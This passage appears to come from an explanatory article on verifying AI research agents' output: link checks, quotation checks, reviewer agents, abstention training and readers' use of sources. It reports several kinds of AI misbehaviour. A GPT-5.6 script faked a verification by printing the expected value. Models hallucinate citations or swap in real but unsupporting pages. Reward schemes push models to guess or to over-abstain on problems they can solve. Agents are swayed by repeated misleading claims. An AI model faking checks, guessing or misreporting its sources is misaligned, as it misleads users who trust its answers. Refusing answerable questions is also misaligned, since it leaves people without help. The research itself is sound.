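| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

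For GPT-5.1, the 0.6% in the text matches the table's figure for dead links alone. It leaves out another 1.8% of links that were likely hallucinated, which is about 87 links, or one for every five answers. The table may include links that the models proposed and later dropped, which could explain part of the difference. By either set of figures, bad links fell by more than 80% for all three models.

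Some of the unknown links are probably bad too. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from their earlier audit in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, GPT-5.1's total would be between 4% and 5%. GPT-5.1's corrected answers had about 11 links each, while the earlier audit counted about 46 per question from the search tool's source lists. Some of the improvement may therefore come from citing fewer pages or from counting different ones.

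A model also has to act on the tool's warnings. In a preliminary trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Forty-eight hallucinated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

The page behind a working link may not support the claim, and correcting links could make an error harder to see. After a check flags a nonexistent source, a model can replace it with a real page on the same subject, and a reader who clicks the link will no longer notice anything wrong. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so it can't show how often this happened.

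Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text, which is not always available. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which a system for detecting wrong citations was almost perfect when it could access the cited papers but only 66% to 80% accurate when they were behind a paywall.

### Requiring word-for-word quotations

A stricter check makes the model quote its source and rejects any quotation that does not appear there. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this check, used at the rental company Airbnb to draft instructions for customer support staff. Claude Opus 4.7 reads a case, searches a set of summary pages and opens the internal articles behind them. It then writes the instructions and selects up to 15 passages as evidence. A short program looks for each passage in the article cited for it,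 ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style, and saves the output only if it finds every passage.

The Airbnb program's check of quotations catches invented quotations, altered wording and passages credited to the wrong article. The manual never mentions `legacy_wake=on`, so the scanner agent could not have quoted it in support of that option. But the agent could have quoted the manual's real sentence about the configuration file and then added the option in its own words. The program would have accepted that answer because it doesn't check instructions. To stop the invented line, it would have to require a quotation for every step.

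An accurate quotation can mislead if it comes from the manual for an older driver version, repeats an error in the source or leaves out a warning in the next sentence. A strict quotation rule would also reject some correct answers. A step that follows from two pages together may have no single sentence that supports it, and errors in the scanned text of an old manual could prevent an exact match.

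On 132 real cases, the system produced 1,769 passages, all of which passed the quotation check, as the design requires. Bako and colleagues did not log how many passages the program rejected, and their comparisons changed the search method and the summary pages but not the check. The trial therefore does not show how many errors the check prevented.

In 131 of 132 cases (99.2%), GPT-4.1 judged the instructions equivalent to ones that experienced staff had approved. It judged the quoted passages sufficient to reconstruct the approved procedure in only 110 cases (83.3%). In the other 22, the quotations were genuine, but the researchers found that the missing steps were mostly ones that staff know but no article contains. Answers to niche questions often depend on unwritten steps too.

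The instructions failed only once, because they were for the wrong phase of the customer's case. The quotation check could not detect this error, which resembles quoting the manual for the wrong software version. The system took about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 to 9 seconds for the company's existing assistant, although most of that time goes into the agent's work as a whole rather than the quotation check. Airbnb's articles are far better maintained than the web pages about an obsolete scanner.

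### Checking a finding before the next search

Both of those checks can come too late to stop an error from spreading to later steps. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) built a research system that reviews each finding before any later search can use it. In their example, a user asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If an agent names Ronald Reagan instead of Jimmy Carter as the president, it could then find accurate facts about the wrong woman and calculate her age correctly.

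The system splits a question into smaller ones and records which depend on which. One agent researches each part, and a second compares the proposed answer with the evidence cited for it. The answer passes only if the second agent decides that the evidence supports it and rules out plausible alternatives. Otherwise, the researching agent receives an explanation and can try again, up to five times.

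The complete system answered 73.3% of 150 difficult questions correctly. Removing the reviewer and the related citation checks lowered this by 16 percentage points, or 24 questions. Of 101 answers that passed after an earlier rejection, 77 differed from the rejected version in the answer itself or its sources. The other 24 changed neither, so the reviewer may have reversed its verdict on some of them.

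The whole system used about 7.3 times as much computation as the next-best system, which scored 57.3%. Turali and colleagues then ran the next-best system eight times per question and took its most common answer. This took slightly more computation than their own system and raised the score to 64.7%, so extra computation alone closed nearly half the gap between the two systems.

If the research ends without an answer, the system can ask the model to write one using only the evidence already collected. This step raised accuracy from 58.0% to 73.3%. The benchmark does not penalise wrong answers, so a last attempt can only help the score, but the owner of a scanner might prefer to be told that the research had failed.

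The trial used one language model and fixed collections of documents. On the live web, a reviewer may never see the decisive page. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested search agents with repeated copies of a misleading claim. With eight copies, agents that had retrieved the primary evidence followed the claim in 25% to 34% of runs, while agents that had not retrieved it followed the claim in 70% to 85%. The copies also crowded out the evidence, which agents reached in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy and 20% to 31% with eight. An agent can apparently weigh a good source once it has one, but a reviewer that sees only what the agent retrieved cannot supply a missing page.

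Developers can also use such reviews to train agents. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a reviewing agent sends failed steps back to be redone, and the recorded corrections become training examples for a new agent.

### Running the commands

A command can fail even when a web page supports it, so running the command is a more direct check. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) defines a loop in which the system performs an action, observes the result, compares it with what the user wanted and corrects any difference. The system has to observe the result by a different method from the one that produced it. Otherwise a check can pass without testing anything, as when GPT-5.6's script for "verifying" an equation printed the expected value without calculating it.

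There seem to be no trials that run an agent's proposed repair commands on a test machine. The closest trial on web research is of Majdoub and colleagues' system, which compiled the programs it wrote but did not run them.

A test machine without the scanner could show whether the driver reports `legacy_wake` as an unknown option. But some programs silently ignore options they don't recognise, so the absence of an error would prove little. With the scanner connected, a tester could try scanning with and without the line. The test machine should be isolated from the user's own, because a wrong command can do damage and an invented package name may belong to a malicious package.

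### Training models to abstain

If no check finds support for a step, the model should leave it out or say that something is missing, but ordinary training can teach it to answer anyway. In *EchoSpec*, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters at first abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After up to 100 steps of standard training as a search agent, it abstained on only 3% to 14%. The training gave wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the drop supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that such grading encourages guessing.

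Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried to correct this by rewarding abstention. They trained another seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia and answer questions that combine facts from several pages. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earned a fixed reward in one version and, in the other, a reward that was higher for questions the model usually got wrong.

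This adaptive reward for abstaining starts at 1 − *p*^γ, where *p* is the model's earlier success rate on the question and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 points on average. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7, so the model should abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.21, so it should answer. During training, the reward falls if the model abstains more than expected and rises if it abstains less.

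The following table converts the results to 1,000 questions, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Adaptive reward, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |
| Adaptive reward, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 426 | 133 | 441 |

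With γ = 0.2, the model gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones, avoiding about seven errors for each correct answer lost. With the fixed reward of 0.2, it made about as many errors but lost 64 correct answers. After the better version of the training, about a third of the answers the model gave were still wrong.

Before these runs, the model had learned to search from a stronger model's examples. Without that training, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. Because abstaining is easier than searching, the model learned to earn that reward before it had learned to earn the larger one.

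Penalising errors can also make a model decline questions it could answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a much smaller model on school mathematics problems without search. With a penalty of about 9 points per wrong answer, the model abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is right more than 90% of the time, and its accuracy never exceeded about 80%. With a penalty of about 3 points, it still answered 94% of the problems. Neither penalty taught it to distinguish the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

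Adaptive training could harm answers to niche questions most, because it rewards abstaining most where the model has done worst. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who ask about less mainstream topics might repeatedly be told there is not enough information. A model trained this way might abstain on the scanner question without looking for the forum post that has part of the answer.

### Readers with search results

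Some errors will get past the software, and the reader then has to find them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether search results help. Their 560 participants, all living in the United States, each rated nine AI answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search for each question. These were the average ratings:

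| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered participants' ratings of both kinds of wrong answer. But even with search results, participants on average rated answers with minor errors closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate". The invented line in the scanner answer would probably look like a minor error.

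Compared with seeing supplied results, running the search themselves made participants rate correct answers higher and feel more confident in those ratings, but it did not make them better at spotting errors. Participants who said they enjoyed demanding thinking were more confident throughout, but they gave lower ratings only to answers with major errors, so their extra confidence about answers with minor errors was not justified.

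Nahar and colleagues tested checking under favourable conditions. They left out obscure topics, and about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer. A search on a niche question may find no page with a correct answer, or only the page the model has already misread. Both groups with search results also rated the AI system lower overall, so companies have little commercial reason to make checking easier.

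### How often people open the links

The participants who searched were required to do so, but in ordinary use many people never open a source. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey for the Association of Online Publishers in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The Brussels Times reports that it was 41% for search results without AI, and that 37% of respondents did not realise that AI can make errors. The association has an interest in the subject because it represents publishers that lose visitors when people don't click.

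In the same survey, about a third of users saw no need to click when they completely trusted the source. This is a problem for repair procedures, because people tend to trust manufacturers' manuals, and citing a real manual can make an invented step seem credible.

Surveys about news differ on how often people click through to sources, partly because they ask different people. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week. If these are the same people, only about 4% of all respondents always or often click through. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered AI search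 answers in six countries, a third said they consistently clicked the source links and 28% said they rarely or never did.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can check the sources of false AI answers themselves. It also reports that chatbot users who click on links are more likely than search users to be verifying something. The article's figures are self-reported, and none concerns technical questions. Someone about to edit a configuration file may be more careful than someone reading the news. Readers who open a manual may also fail to find the relevant page.

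### Which check would stop each scanner error

The scanner agent's own errors appear below with some variations on them.

| Error | What would stop it | What it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a nonexistent "Legacy Scanner Handbook" | Link check, or a reader's click | – |
| Citing the real manual for `legacy_wake=on` | Support check, or a required quotation for every step | Link check |
| Searching for errors that `legacy_wake` causes | Support check before the next search | Link check of the final answer |
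| Taking the fax program's similar option as confirmation | Support check that also rules out alternatives | Link check, quotation check |
| Quoting a fix that works only on the older Linux release | Test with the scanner on the current release | Link check, quotation check |
| Repeating an option that the forum poster invented | Test with the scanner | Link check, quotation check, support check |

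The best time to intervene is just after the agent writes `legacy_wake=on`, because the next search and the supposed confirmation both depend on that line. A reviewer with the manual's text could reject the line then. The agent would still have the right file and identification number, but not a complete fix. A model trained to abstain could report the file and number and say that it had not found what the current release needs. If the line still reached the owner, he could search the manual for `legacy_wake` and find nothing.
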